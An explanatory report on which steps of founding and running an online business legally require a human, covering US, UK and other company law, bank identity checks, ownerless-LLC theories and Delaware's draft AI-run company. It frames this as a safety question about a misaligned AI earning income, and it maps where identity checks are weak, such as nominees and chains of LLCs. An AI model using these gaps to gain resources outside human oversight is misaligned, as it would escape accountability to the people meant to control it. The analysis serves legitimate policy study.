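# Where an online business still needs a human, and whether AI could do without one

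## What counts as needing a human

An online business sells goods, software or services over the internet, and one person can run it. Before the first sale, the founder has to deal with a state office that registers companies, a tax agency, a bank, a payment processor, and usually a marketplace or an app store. Each of them expects to deal with a human at some point. A *human touchpoint* is any step where a law, a contract or a platform's practice calls for a human. Some touchpoints happen once, at sign-up, and take a few minutes, while others bind a named person for as long as the business runs.

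There was little reason to examine these expectations while only people could do the work. That has changed with AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists business uses that include managing a whole sales pipeline and interviewing customers for feedback. *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (International Business Times, 2026) describes solo entrepreneurs who already use agents to handle sales emails and monitor their finances. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a founder who used AI tools to set up his shop's website, generate its advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted customers the wrong prices, he honored those prices.

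Some companies have gone further and put agents in charge of day-to-day operations. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, bought three small digital businesses for a network of agents to run, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by the company's own figures, one business has raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another is 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge.

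In a harder test that began on November 30, 2026, Andon Labs, a research group that lets AI agents run real businesses, had three leading models each start five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and run them for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents made 12 sales worth $825.91 and that all 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total before the cost of computing. Many human founders would also have lost money after three days, so the losses are weak evidence about what an agent could earn in a year. The conversion rate is perhaps more informative. The best seller, Claude Fable 5.2, turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. Each business also came with a US bank account, a debit card and card processing, so the test measured how well agents trade far more than whether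 they could get those accounts themselves. Agents can now set up a shop, advertise it, answer its customers and make sales, but they do not yet reliably turn a profit alone.

AI safety researchers ask where a human is still necessary because a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend, could use income to rent computers, buy services and pay people. The steps of founding a business are among the few points on the way to that income where someone expects a person to appear. The AI's goal need not be sinister. In ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network imagines an agent told to design the most appealing shoe, which starts selling shoes to find out whether it has succeeded.

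### Persons and agents

In law, the word "person" covers more than human beings. Under the working definition in COHUBICOL's *Legal subject*, a legal subject is an entity that can act in law, hold rights and owe obligations, and most legal systems recognize two types: *natural persons*, who are human beings, and *legal persons*, which are all other entities with that status, usually companies. A company can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, but it can't show its face to a camera or be imprisoned.

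Whether a rule requires a human therefore depends on its exact wording. The Delaware Code's *Board of directors* requires every member of a corporation's board to be "a natural person", which excludes other companies as well as software. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), requires each business to name a *responsible party* who controls it and its money. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* requires this to be "a person, not an entity", except for government bodies, so "person" there means a human. In the law of agency, "person" also includes corporations and governments. A company may be enough to satisfy a rule that requires only a "person".

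Agency law governs one person acting for another. Its standard US summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who led its drafting, explains its definition of agency in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*. An agency relationship arises when one person, the *principal*, agrees that another, the *agent*, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. For example, a sales representative who signs an order within the limits of the job binds the employer to it.

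An AI agent is not an agent in this sense, because principal and agent must both be persons, and a computer program holds no rights and owes no obligations. DeMott therefore classes it with the typewriter and the fax machine, as an instrument of whoever uses it. An employer can sometimes escape liability for harm a worker did while on a private errand, but the user of a program has no such defense, even if the program malfunctioned in a way that neither its user nor its designer foresaw.

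DeMott was writing around 2006 about programs that worked within limits fixed in advance, and the comparison with a typewriter looks more strained now. Desai and Riedl observe that agents built on language models have no discrete limit to the actions they can generate. They still regard these agents as software, and think it a mistake to apply the law of human agents to them directly. The one ruling they discuss fits DeMott's result. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its customer-service chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a fare. This is only one decision, and courts may treat more independent systems differently. For now it is safest to assume that courts will hold the person using an AI agent responsible for whatever it does in business.

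### Owners, and people who lend their names

Financial firms find out whom they are dealing with through *know your customer* (KYC) checks on individuals and *know your business* (KYB) checks on companies. A KYB check covers "the entity itself and the people behind it", according to Solaris' *Know Your Customer (KYC) / Know Your Business (KYB)*. A KYB check on a small private company therefore normally includes a KYC check on at least one person.

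That somebody is usually the *beneficial owner*, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if the papers name someone else. The US rule for banks, *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers every individual who directly or indirectly owns 25% or more of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it, such as a chief executive. A customer under the full rule has between one and five beneficial owners, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a guide for US bank examiners, because at most four people can each own 25% and the bank must always identify one person who controls or manages the company. In a one-person company, the same person fills both roles. Even if software made every management decision, the bank would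 still need an individual's name.

FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, introduced the rule in *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) because it worried that criminals and corrupt officials could bank anonymously behind companies. It assumed that a human was ultimately behind each company and wanted to know who. A check designed to identify that person may not be good at detecting that no such person exists.

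A *nominee* lends a name to a company without controlling it. Open Ownership's *How to capture information on nominees in beneficial ownership data* quotes international guidance from March 2023, which describes a nominee as someone who holds a role in a company on the instructions of a "nominator" with a stronger claim to own or control it. The arrangement is legal in some places, and one recommended remedy is to disclose it. The IRS is stricter about tax numbers. A nominee may not apply for a business's tax number, and a company that has listed a nominee must correct the entry.

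### Where a demand comes from

Some touchpoints are required by statute or regulation. For example, a founder cannot negotiate away Delaware's rule on directors, because only the legislature can change it.

Other requirements come from a platform's contract. The payment processor Checkout.com, in *Required verification information for US businesses*, requires each business to appoint an "authorized signatory" as well as to identify its ultimate owner. A company can change such terms whenever it likes unless they merely pass on a legal duty, as they often do. Stripe, for example, asks for details of the individuals behind each account because its regulators and financial partners require them, according to its *Business Rep/Owner Tax ID requirements for US Companies*.

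The remaining human steps are company practice, though they are easy to mistake for legal requirements. Companies can tighten or loosen them without a change in the law. The federal bank rule requires a bank to verify each beneficial owner by procedures suited to the risk, and it allows photocopies of documents. It doesn't mention a selfie or a video call, although many online firms ask for one. Stripe can sometimes verify an account from typed-in details alone and at other times asks for a scan of a government ID, so founders may face different checks under the same legal duty.

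Officials do not always distinguish legal requirements from office routine either. In 2025 Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told a state commission that an AI agent probably could not start a limited liability company (LLC) because of the "human touches" in the state's policies, according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. It is unclear from her remark which of those touches the law requires.

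### What the human is there to supply

Touchpoints also differ in function. At some, the human supplies an identity that somebody can check against a document or database. At others, the human supplies a decision, usually by signing something or certifying that certain facts are true. Sometimes the human is there to be sued or punished if things go wrong. A company can fill part of this last role, since it can owe money and lose a lawsuit, but the threat of prison deters only humans.

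In a small firm one person does the work, proves their identity and bears the losses, which makes it easy to miss that different parties can perform these functions. Suppose an AI agent fills in a payment processor's application for a company. The company's manager shows her face to the camera for the identity check. The owner has personally guaranteed the company's debts, so when refunds exceed the money in the account, the processor pursues him for the shortfall.

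Andon Labs signed the lease on a Stockholm café and then had an AI agent run it, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that at the company's San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their formal employer. In both cases, a landlord or worker with a grievance could pursue the company, even if its staff had little to do with the decision.

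"Does this step need a human?" is too coarse a question, because an agent may complete a form without supplying an identity, and a person may pass an identity check without agreeing to be held responsible for anything.

### The example business

The example throughout is an invented US company whose single owner is also its only manager. It sells a $20 software tool to customers worldwide, through its own website and an app store, and a few physical goods on an online marketplace. The table lists the steps from the company's formation to its first dispute, though their order can vary a little. The last column gives the human's main function at each step.

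| Step | What happens | What the human mainly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form the company | The founder files papers with a state. A Delaware corporation must have at least one human director. | A decision, and someone to answer for it |
| 2. Get a tax number | The company applies to the IRS for an employer identification number (EIN) and names its responsible party. | An identity, and a contact for the tax agency |
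| 3. Open a bank account | The individual who opens the account certifies who the beneficial owners are, and the bank verifies them. | An identity and a certification |
| 4. Accept card payments | A payment processor collects details of the company, its representative and its owner. | An identity |
| 5. List the tool in an app store | The owner opens a developer account and accepts the store's terms. | An identity and consent to a contract |
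| 6. List the goods on a marketplace | The owner opens a seller account, and the marketplace checks who is selling. | An identity |
| 7. Trade | The business advertises, delivers, answers customers and gives refunds. | Usually nothing that software cannot do |
| 8. Report income and file taxes | Platforms report what they have paid out, and the company files its returns. | A signature, with penalties for false statements |
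| 9. Keep the records current | The company reports a new responsible party to the IRS within 60 days. | Someone the authorities can still reach |
| 10. Answer the first dispute | A customer asks their bank to reverse a card payment (a *chargeback*), and the company accepts the loss or contests it. | A decision, and someone to bear the loss |

Trading takes up most of the working week in a business like this, and agents already do it. The other nine steps take far less time, and at several of them speed and skill don't matter because the institution involved requires a particular person's name.

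## Forming a company from a distance, and who must direct it

The example business begins when someone sends a form to a state office. Four roles are easy to confuse here because a sole founder usually fills three of them. The *filer* signs and submits the papers. The *owner* holds the shares, or the membership interest in an LLC. The *director* of a corporation, or the *manager* of an LLC, decides what the company does. The *registered agent* keeps an in-state address where courts and officials can deliver legal papers. Founders who live elsewhere normally pay a firm to do this.

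### What Delaware asks for

The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* requires the certificate that creates an LLC to give only the company's name, its registered office, and the name and address of its registered agent. One or more "authorized persons" must sign it. The certificate need not name a manager or an owner, whom the Act calls a member. Members and managers don't have to be human, because the Act defines both as "persons", a term that covers partnerships and other entities as well as natural persons.

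A Delaware corporation, by contrast, needs at least one human director, but the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* otherwise requires little of that person. Directors need not own shares unless the company's documents require it. They can meet outside the state or by telephone, or act without a meeting if they all consent in writing or electronically. The board can also let others manage the business under its direction. A sole director could meet these requirements from a laptop abroad, approving decisions that an AI agent had prepared.

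The law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from other people with expert competence, but an AI agent is none of these. A director who followed an agent's bad advice might have to argue that the agent's output was part of the company's "records", on which directors may also rely.

Delaware does not check the identity of the people named in these papers. In 2023 Eric Lorber, a former Treasury adviser, told a House committee that a Russian oligarch could in theory form a US corporation in somebody else's name and nobody would verify it. Two US senators quote his testimony in a letter to the Treasury (Whitehouse and Grassley, 2025). So although the law requires directors to be human, nobody checks that they are when a corporation is formed. A corporation must also list its directors in a public annual report, but filling in that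 form does not prove they are human.

Every Delaware company must also give its registered agent the name of a natural person as its "communications contact", according to eMinutes' *Delaware Agent for Service of Process*. The agent must keep that information and may resign if the company fails to supply a contact. The agent itself can be a company, and the Delaware Code even allows a corporation to be its own agent if it has the required office in the state. Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 98* (2025), a bill to amend the LLC law, sets out the duty of an agent that is an entity to keep a business office in Delaware that is generally open. The Delaware Division of Corporations publishes a list of agents with a warning that the state does not regulate them.

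The contact need not own or manage the company, and the name is kept in a private firm's files, not on the public register. Still, the contact is a continuing requirement, unlike the signature on the certificate. Delaware's secretary of state has spoken of "human touches" in forming an LLC. The signature and the contact are probably the best examples in the statute, though an entity may be able to authorize the signature.

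### The United Kingdom starts checking

The UK's Companies Act requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. For most of its history the registrar, Companies House, accepted directors' names without verifying them. Since 18 November 2025, directors have had to verify their identities before a new company can be formed, and a new director of an existing company must do so before taking up the post.

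The check also covers owners and others who control the company, called *persons with significant control* (PSCs). According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), a PSC may hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or influence key decisions without any formal ownership. A relative who has retired from the family firm but still approves its major decisions could be one. PSCs of a new company have 14 days after its formation to verify their identity.

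People verify their identity through GOV.UK One Login, the government's online identity service, or through an authorized provider. Each person then receives a unique code that links them to every role they hold on the register, according to *Companies House approach to enforcement of identity verification compliance* (Menzies, 2025). For most people, this is a one-time gate that takes a few minutes, according to PQ Magazine's *Identity verification rollout*. The company must still file a *confirmation statement* every year confirming that its details are correct.

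Existing directors had a transition year, with deadlines tied to those annual statements. By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors and 42% of PSCs had given Companies House a verified identity, according to Geary (2026), in *Millions of directors still unverified*. By 11 November, a week before the transition ended, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements linked to their confirmation statement and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement, according to Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the June figures count people and the November figures count companies.

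Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) adds that the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, about one for every 160 verified appointments. Many of the corrections may have only fixed misspellings, so the number is weak evidence of how many false identities the register contained.

The first prosecutions over identity verification by the Insolvency Service, which investigates misconduct by directors, reached court in September 2026. Its *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes three convictions. The court fined two directors £166 and £80, plus costs, for acting while unverified. The third, who had verified his own identity, received the largest fine, £307, for knowingly letting a colleague continue unverified. All three were also convicted over a late confirmation statement.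 Fines of this size would not trouble a serious fraudster. The third conviction seems the most important, because it gives verified directors a reason to watch unverified colleagues. Companies House can also refer cases that end in disqualification, and it plans to mark overdue verifications on the public register.

The UK will not check the identity of people who submit company documents until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Learnsignal's *Companies House Identity Verification* (2026). Knights' *companies house extends the deadline for compulsory id checks* explains that the registrar wanted to finish with directors and people with significant control first and to respond to feedback. For now, software could prepare and submit much of the paperwork for a company whose directors have verified their identities. The check on directors cannot establish that they make any decisions.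 A nominee with a genuine passport would pass, though their real name would then be on the register and they could be prosecuted under it.

### Residents, notaries and digital identity cards

Some places require a company to have a human director who lives there, within reach of the local courts. Singapore's Companies Act requires every director to be a natural person aged at least 18, and at least one to live in Singapore. Australia's Corporations Act sets the same rules for private companies, with at least one director living in Australia. Hong Kong's Companies Ordinance requires a private company to have at least one human director, who may live anywhere, but the company secretary must be based in Hong Kong.

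A foreigner can remotely form a company in a country that requires a resident director, but usually has to pay a resident to join the board. This has created a trade in nominee directors. Since 2025 Singapore has required anyone who serves as a nominee director as a business to be appointed through a registered corporate service provider, which must first judge whether that person is fit for the role. Australia has focused on directors' identities instead. Since 2021 it has required each director to personally obtain an identification number, which they keep for life.

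European countries have moved company formation online while keeping strong identity checks. Estonia's e-Residency program gives foreigners a state-issued digital identity card that lets them sign company papers from anywhere. Applicants must first undergo a background check, then collect the card in person and have their fingerprints taken. In Germany, a notary has to record the formation of a GmbH, the usual form of private company. Since August 2022, founders who contribute cash have been able to meet the notary by video, proving who they are with an electronic identity and a photograph read from the chip of an official document.

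A 2019 EU directive requires member states to offer fully online formation for at least some types of limited company. Officials may require a founder to appear in person only in individual cases, such as when they suspect a false identity. The European Commission has also proposed an optional EU-wide company form, known as EU Inc., which founders would register online, with a target of 48 hours. A single online procedure would make it easier to form a company across borders, but faster registration would not by itself remove the need for a human.

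| Place and company type | Who must be human | Remote formation | Identity check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware corporation | Every director, and a communications contact | Yes | None by the state | Never, though directors' names go into an annual report |
| Delaware LLC | A communications contact, but no owner or manager | Yes | None by the state | Never, though the contact must stay current |
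| UK private company | At least one director | Yes | Online or through an authorized provider, for directors and PSCs | Usually once |
| Singapore private company | Every director, at least one of them resident | Yes, for foreigners through a local service firm | State digital login for residents, and the firm's own checks for foreigners | At the start, then according to risk |
| Hong Kong private company | At least one director | Yes, often through a licensed service firm | The service firm checks its clients | At the start, then according to risk |
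| Australian private company | Every director, at least one of them resident | Yes | Proof of identity for each director's number | Once |
| Estonian private company, through e-Residency | Every member of the management board | Yes, after collecting the card | Background check and fingerprints | For each new card |
| German GmbH | Every managing director | Yes, by video for cash formations | A notary checks an electronic identity and photograph | At each notarized step |

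All these places allow some form of remote company formation. They differ mainly in whether anyone verifies the human the law requires and whether that human must live locally.

### The United States stops asking who owns its companies

While the UK was verifying directors and owners, the US federal government was abandoning its attempt to record them. Congress had passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 because the states generally did not ask who owned the companies they created. Under rules that took effect in January 2024, most small companies had to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN and update the report when the facts changed. New companies also had to report the *company applicant*, the individual who filed the papers or directed the filing. A Delaware certificate can leave out both the owner and the applicant.

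The requirement barely operated. Federal courts in Texas blocked it nationwide around the end of 2024. The Treasury stopped enforcing it against US citizens and domestic companies in March 2025, soon after the last of those orders was lifted. FinCEN then exempted them in an interim rule, and its final rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026), made the exemption permanent when it took effect on August 14, 2026.

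Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state must still report their beneficial owners, and they can leave out any owners or applicants who are US persons. According to Aschettino in *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, FinCEN estimates that there are about 28,000 such companies, while the original rule would have covered some 33 million domestic businesses. The example company has nothing to report because it was formed in Delaware, even if its owner lives overseas.

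The government's case is based on cost. The Act lets the Treasury secretary exempt a class of companies if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. Secretary Scott Bessent made that finding for all domestic companies, and the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed in writing. He reasoned that most small businesses are honest and that investigators have other ways to find owners. FinCEN had estimated that initial reports would cost $21.7 billion in the first year and $3.3 billion a year afterwards. The first-year cost averages about $660 for each of 33 million companies. That is a real burden on a business that sells a $20 tool.

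The value of the lost information is much less clear. In its interim rule, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), FinCEN admitted that it had not been able to do the analysis needed to determine that value, and that its estimates were partly speculative. It also acknowledged that the Treasury's 2022 risk assessments had identified the lack of timely ownership information as a key weakness. The exemption may still be defensible, but FinCEN did not show that the reports would have been of little use.

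Critics also object that the remaining duty is easy to avoid, because it depends on where the company was formed, which the founder chooses. A foreigner who would have to report a foreign company can form a US LLC instead and report nothing. Business Law Today's *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?* points out that an existing foreign company can do much the same by moving its American operations into a US subsidiary. FinCEN left the rule unchanged after commenters raised this objection, according to Haynes Boone's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers* (2026). The agency relied on existing investigative tools and on banks, which must still identify a company's owners when it opens an account.

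That answer is only partly convincing. A bank's check applies to a company only if it opens an account with an institution the rule covers, and an investigator must first find out which institution that was. But the federal database relied on what companies reported about themselves, so someone willing to use a false name or a nominee could have lied, although a willful lie would have been an offense. The database would probably have been more useful for tracing people later than for stopping a determined impostor from forming a company.

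FinCEN also plans to delete the data it collected on domestic companies and US persons. It will identify US persons by documents such as passports and driver's licenses and delete their data all at once, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Any data on US persons that is filed after February 10, 2027 will stay in the database.

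The reversal may not be final. In late October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn it. They argue in their complaint that "the executive branch cannot repeal a law by rulemaking" (Singh, 2026, *Trump administration sued over rollback of corporate ownership reporting rules*). They also asked the court to halt the deletion, which they consider a breach of federal record-keeping law. It was unclear at the time whether the deletion had begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

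The Act remains in force, so a later administration could bring back domestic reporting through a new rule, without new legislation, but it would have to collect any deleted data again. A federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to the Act in December 2025, and a petition to the Supreme Court was pending when Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* appeared. Some states may also act on their own. Since January 2026, New York has required foreign LLCs registered there to disclose their ownership, as Troutman Pepper Locke notes, though this does not apply to a domestic company like the one in the example.

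### When the director is another company

The distinction between a human and a legal person matters most when one company directs another. A Delaware corporation cannot have another company as its only director. A UK company can have a corporate director, but it must also have at least one human director. The UK Parliament voted in 2015 to ban corporate directors, with exceptions, but the ban was still not in force when identity verification began ten years later. A Delaware LLC can have another company as its sole manager, and that manager can itself be an LLC managed by another company.

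Some human normally makes decisions for B, but English law has been reluctant to treat that person as a director of A. In *Holland v Revenue and Customs* (2010), the tax authority pursued a man who ran a company that was the sole director of 42 others. Those companies had paid dividends while they owed tax, and then became insolvent. The UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that he was not a director of the 42 companies, because he had acted for them only as a director of the company that directed them. The arrangement dated from before the UK required a human on every board, and the case illustrates why such a rule might be wanted.

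Delaware's courts have been more willing to look past the intermediate company to the people who control it. In *USACafes*, a 1991 case about a partnership managed by a corporation, the Court of Chancery held that the corporation's directors themselves owed duties to the partnership, including at least a duty not to use their control of the partnership's property to enrich themselves at its expense. Later decisions applied this reasoning to LLCs with corporate managers. A court can therefore hold a human responsible even where the statute did not require one to be named, but only if a claimant can find that person and show that they were in control.

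Delaware law requires a corporation to have at least one human on its board. But an LLC managed by another LLC can comply with the state's formation rules by naming only one human, a communications contact who may have no power over the company.

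## Can a company exist with no human in it?

When one LLC manages another, there may be no human in charge, but Delaware law still expects the company to have an owner. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that the owner could leave too. In that article and a longer one the next year, he described how software could come to control a company under existing US law. His argument has four steps:

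1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member. State law lets members run an LLC under almost any *operating agreement*, the private contract that sets the company's rules.
2. The operating agreement commits the company to act as a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person withdraws, and the agreement provides that the company will continue without members.
4. The company remains a legal person. No member remains to change the agreement, so the software effectively controls something that can own property, make contracts and sue.

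The software never becomes a legal person itself. It controls one, which gives it most of the same practical powers.

### Where the argument could fail

The first step is the most secure, because the stated policy of Delaware's LLC Act is to give the greatest possible effect to freedom of contract. But an operating agreement cannot remove the implied duty of good faith, and the state's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to cancel an LLC that abuses its powers.

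The second step addresses the objection that only a "person" can be a member or manager, and software is not one. Bayern argues that the software doesn't need to be either, because an agreement can bind a company to follow a program's output, much as a contract can tie a price to a published index. A landlord or bank may still want a human signature, but the company could hire someone to sign. The argument seems legally right, although the person hired could refuse, quit or report the company to the police.

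The third step is the most doubtful. In Delaware, an LLC with no members dissolves unless a new member joins within 90 days, or within another period that the operating agreement sets. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, also has a 90-day limit. Bayern points out that this limit is not on the model law's list of rules that an agreement may not change, so an agreement could remove it. Matthew Scherer, in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019), argued that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not accept the result. Scherer probably has the better argument. The 90 days look like time to find a new owner, and a judge would need some persuading that the legislature meant to let a company go without one forever.

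Bayern also described a version that avoids the problem, in which two LLCs each become the other's only member and software directs both. Neither company lacks a member, so the dissolution rule does not apply. A court could still treat the loop as a sham, but it would need a reason outside the rule's wording. No court appears to have ruled on either version.

Even a valid ownerless company would have trouble doing business. The IRS requires a human responsible party, and a US bank must identify an individual who controls the company. Bayern's reply, as his title suggests, is that software can hold bitcoin without a bank. That would not help the example business much, because its customers pay by card and through an app store. His argument also begins with a human who chooses to set up the company and then leave it. An AI system acting alone would need an accomplice or a false name even to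 start setting one up.

### A warning and an invitation

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument but was much more pessimistic about its consequences. His paper *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) takes its title from his term for legal entities that no human controls. He expected them to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish helps most. He also doubted that governments could stop them, because US states do not know who controls the companies they create, companies can easily move to another jurisdiction, and states compete for the fees companies pay.

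*Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law*, a 2023 essay in Science by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, treated the same legal possibility as something to prepare for. According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, the essay claims that several states have no law that plainly rules out a company run by an AI agent with no human in charge. This claim is weaker than saying the law allows such a company, and easier to defend.

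Some evidence points to the competition LoPucki predicted. Spotlight Delaware reports that company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that the secretary of state said a new type of company could be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a company that needs no human shareholder or director, according to Mentat's *The human-optional corporation*.

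### States that deny AI legal personhood

Some states have instead passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of "person" in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI, bodies of water, plants and weather, among other things.

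These laws do not clearly block Bayern's arrangement, because they stop software from being a legal person, and his software only controls a company that is already one. A bill that Ohio legislators introduced in September 2025 came closer to blocking it. The bill would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, or in any similar role. A company might still be able to argue that the bill does not cover software that holds no position, even if the company has agreed to follow the software's output.

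### Counting the humans in Delaware's draft

In 2025, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, spoke of the "human touches" in forming an LLC and asked the state's AI Commission whether Delaware should let an AI agent form one, Government Technology reports. A legislative resolution had assigned the commission to draft a law by January 2026, according to Delaware News.

The resulting draft, Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2 and would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which only an AI agent may manage. AICs would exist inside a *regulatory sandbox*, a program in which officials let approved firms test something new and can suspend some of the usual rules. The draft defines an "individual" as "a living human being", so it is fairly easy to see where it requires one.

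| Position | Who can fill it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | An AI agent | Runs the business and records every action it takes |
| Sole member | A Delaware company or similar entity, while the sandbox lasts | Funds the AIC, signs its filings and brings its lawsuits |
| Member representative | An individual | Acts for the member and accepts the authority of Delaware's courts |
| Point of contact | An individual | Deals with the officials who run the sandbox |
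| Signer of a filing | The member, or an agent acting for it | Affirms under penalty of perjury that the filing is accurate |
| Registered agent | A person or firm that also serves more than 50 other entities | Accepts legal papers at a Delaware office where an individual is generally present |

The owner of the example business could not apply to the sandbox personally, though the company could. The draft's definition of a member includes individuals, but the sandbox accepts applications only from entities formed in Delaware, and the applicant must become the AIC's sole member.

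The perjury clause is also weaker than it looks. The signer can be a company, which cannot go to prison, and the draft does not expressly require an agent signing for the member to be human. Someone who loses money by relying on a false filing can sue the signer or the member, but only if that party knew the information was wrong. The draft presumes that the AI agent and the AIC know whatever the agent can derive from its training, but it does not presume the same of the member.

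One person could serve as member representative and point of contact and sign the filings. The registered agent supplies a second human, who may know only the business's name. So the practical minimum is about two people, and neither has to own the company or direct the software.

Still, the draft is stricter than ordinary LLC law in several ways. It blocks Bayern's third step, because an AIC with no member dissolves and the operating agreement cannot change that. If the AI agent stops working, the member must appoint another within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime. Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the draft's principal author, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits, but under the draft's text only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights.

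An AIC also cannot be the member of another AIC, which prevents the simplest chain of companies run by software. But the ban does not mention an ordinary LLC that an AIC owns. As drafted, such an LLC might qualify as a member, and the officials who approve applications would have to notice that an AIC owned it.

### Does anyone have to understand the business?

The draft comes closest to requiring this when a company applies. A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, must decide whether the application shows "an adequate understanding of the innovation". It must also be satisfied with the plan for monitoring the test and ending it. The applicant must swear that it is technically able to shut the agent down.

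But the applicant is an entity, and the draft does not say which human must have the required understanding on its behalf. If the member is an LLC managed by another LLC, the only individuals the law requires may be contacts who pass on messages. The committee also makes its judgment only once, before the business starts trading. The operating agreement must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training, but the member can change all of these without amending the agreement, as long as the summary stays accurate.

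The member has a better reason to pay attention because it can lose its protection from the AIC's debts if it "should have known" that the business had strayed outside its stated purpose. This will matter less to a member with few assets. The committee can attach conditions to an approval, so it could require that a named individual understand the business and stay responsible for it, but the draft doesn't oblige it to do so.

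These safeguards may also be temporary. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that "we want to be able to exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" if the tests go well, according to Spotlight Delaware. The sandbox chapter contains both the committee's review and a rule that AICs may test their services only on other entities, which would stop the example business from selling its $20 tool to an ordinary consumer. A permanent AIC law without that chapter would let individuals own AICs directly, without requiring any official to check whether they understood what they owned.

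### A defendant with money, and a shield for its owner

The case for the AIC is that it gives injured people someone to sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that businesses will use autonomous agents whatever the law says, and that a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They expect the activity to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure if it has no lawful home in the United States. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach also sees an accountability gap that existing law cannot close alone, because that law depends on identifying who is responsible and making sure there are funds to pay. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez both have a stake in the AIC, since he founded Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing it, and her office would run the sandbox.

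An AIC would be easier to find than many online sellers. Its certificate names its member, and its agent's actions leave a record. It must tell each business it deals with who stands behind it and when the test will end. It must also hold a minimum amount of cash, and its assets must exceed its debts by at least that amount. The draft lets the secretary of state set the amount, so nobody can yet tell whether an AIC could pay for serious harm.

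In return, the member gets protection from liability. On DeMott's account of agency law, whoever uses a program is responsible for what it does, and the Air Canada ruling came out the same way. Patrick Callahan, who chaired the committee behind the draft, therefore overstates the gap when he says that no clear party is accountable when AI agents' transactions go wrong. The draft would reverse the existing rule for members of AICs. As long as the AIC had adequate capital at the time, its member would not be liable under agency law or merely because the AIC was its instrument. This would leave a victim better off if the user is penniless or untraceable, but worse off if the user is a large company that would otherwise have had to pay in full.

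The shield has exceptions where the member used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let it act outside its stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" broadly enough to include violations that the member should have recognized. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, still thinks the shield is too generous and its justification underdeveloped, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). His criticism seems fair for harm that nobody intended or foresaw, which autonomous software is especially likely to cause. If an agent injures someone while pursuing the company's stated purpose, the exceptions might not apply.

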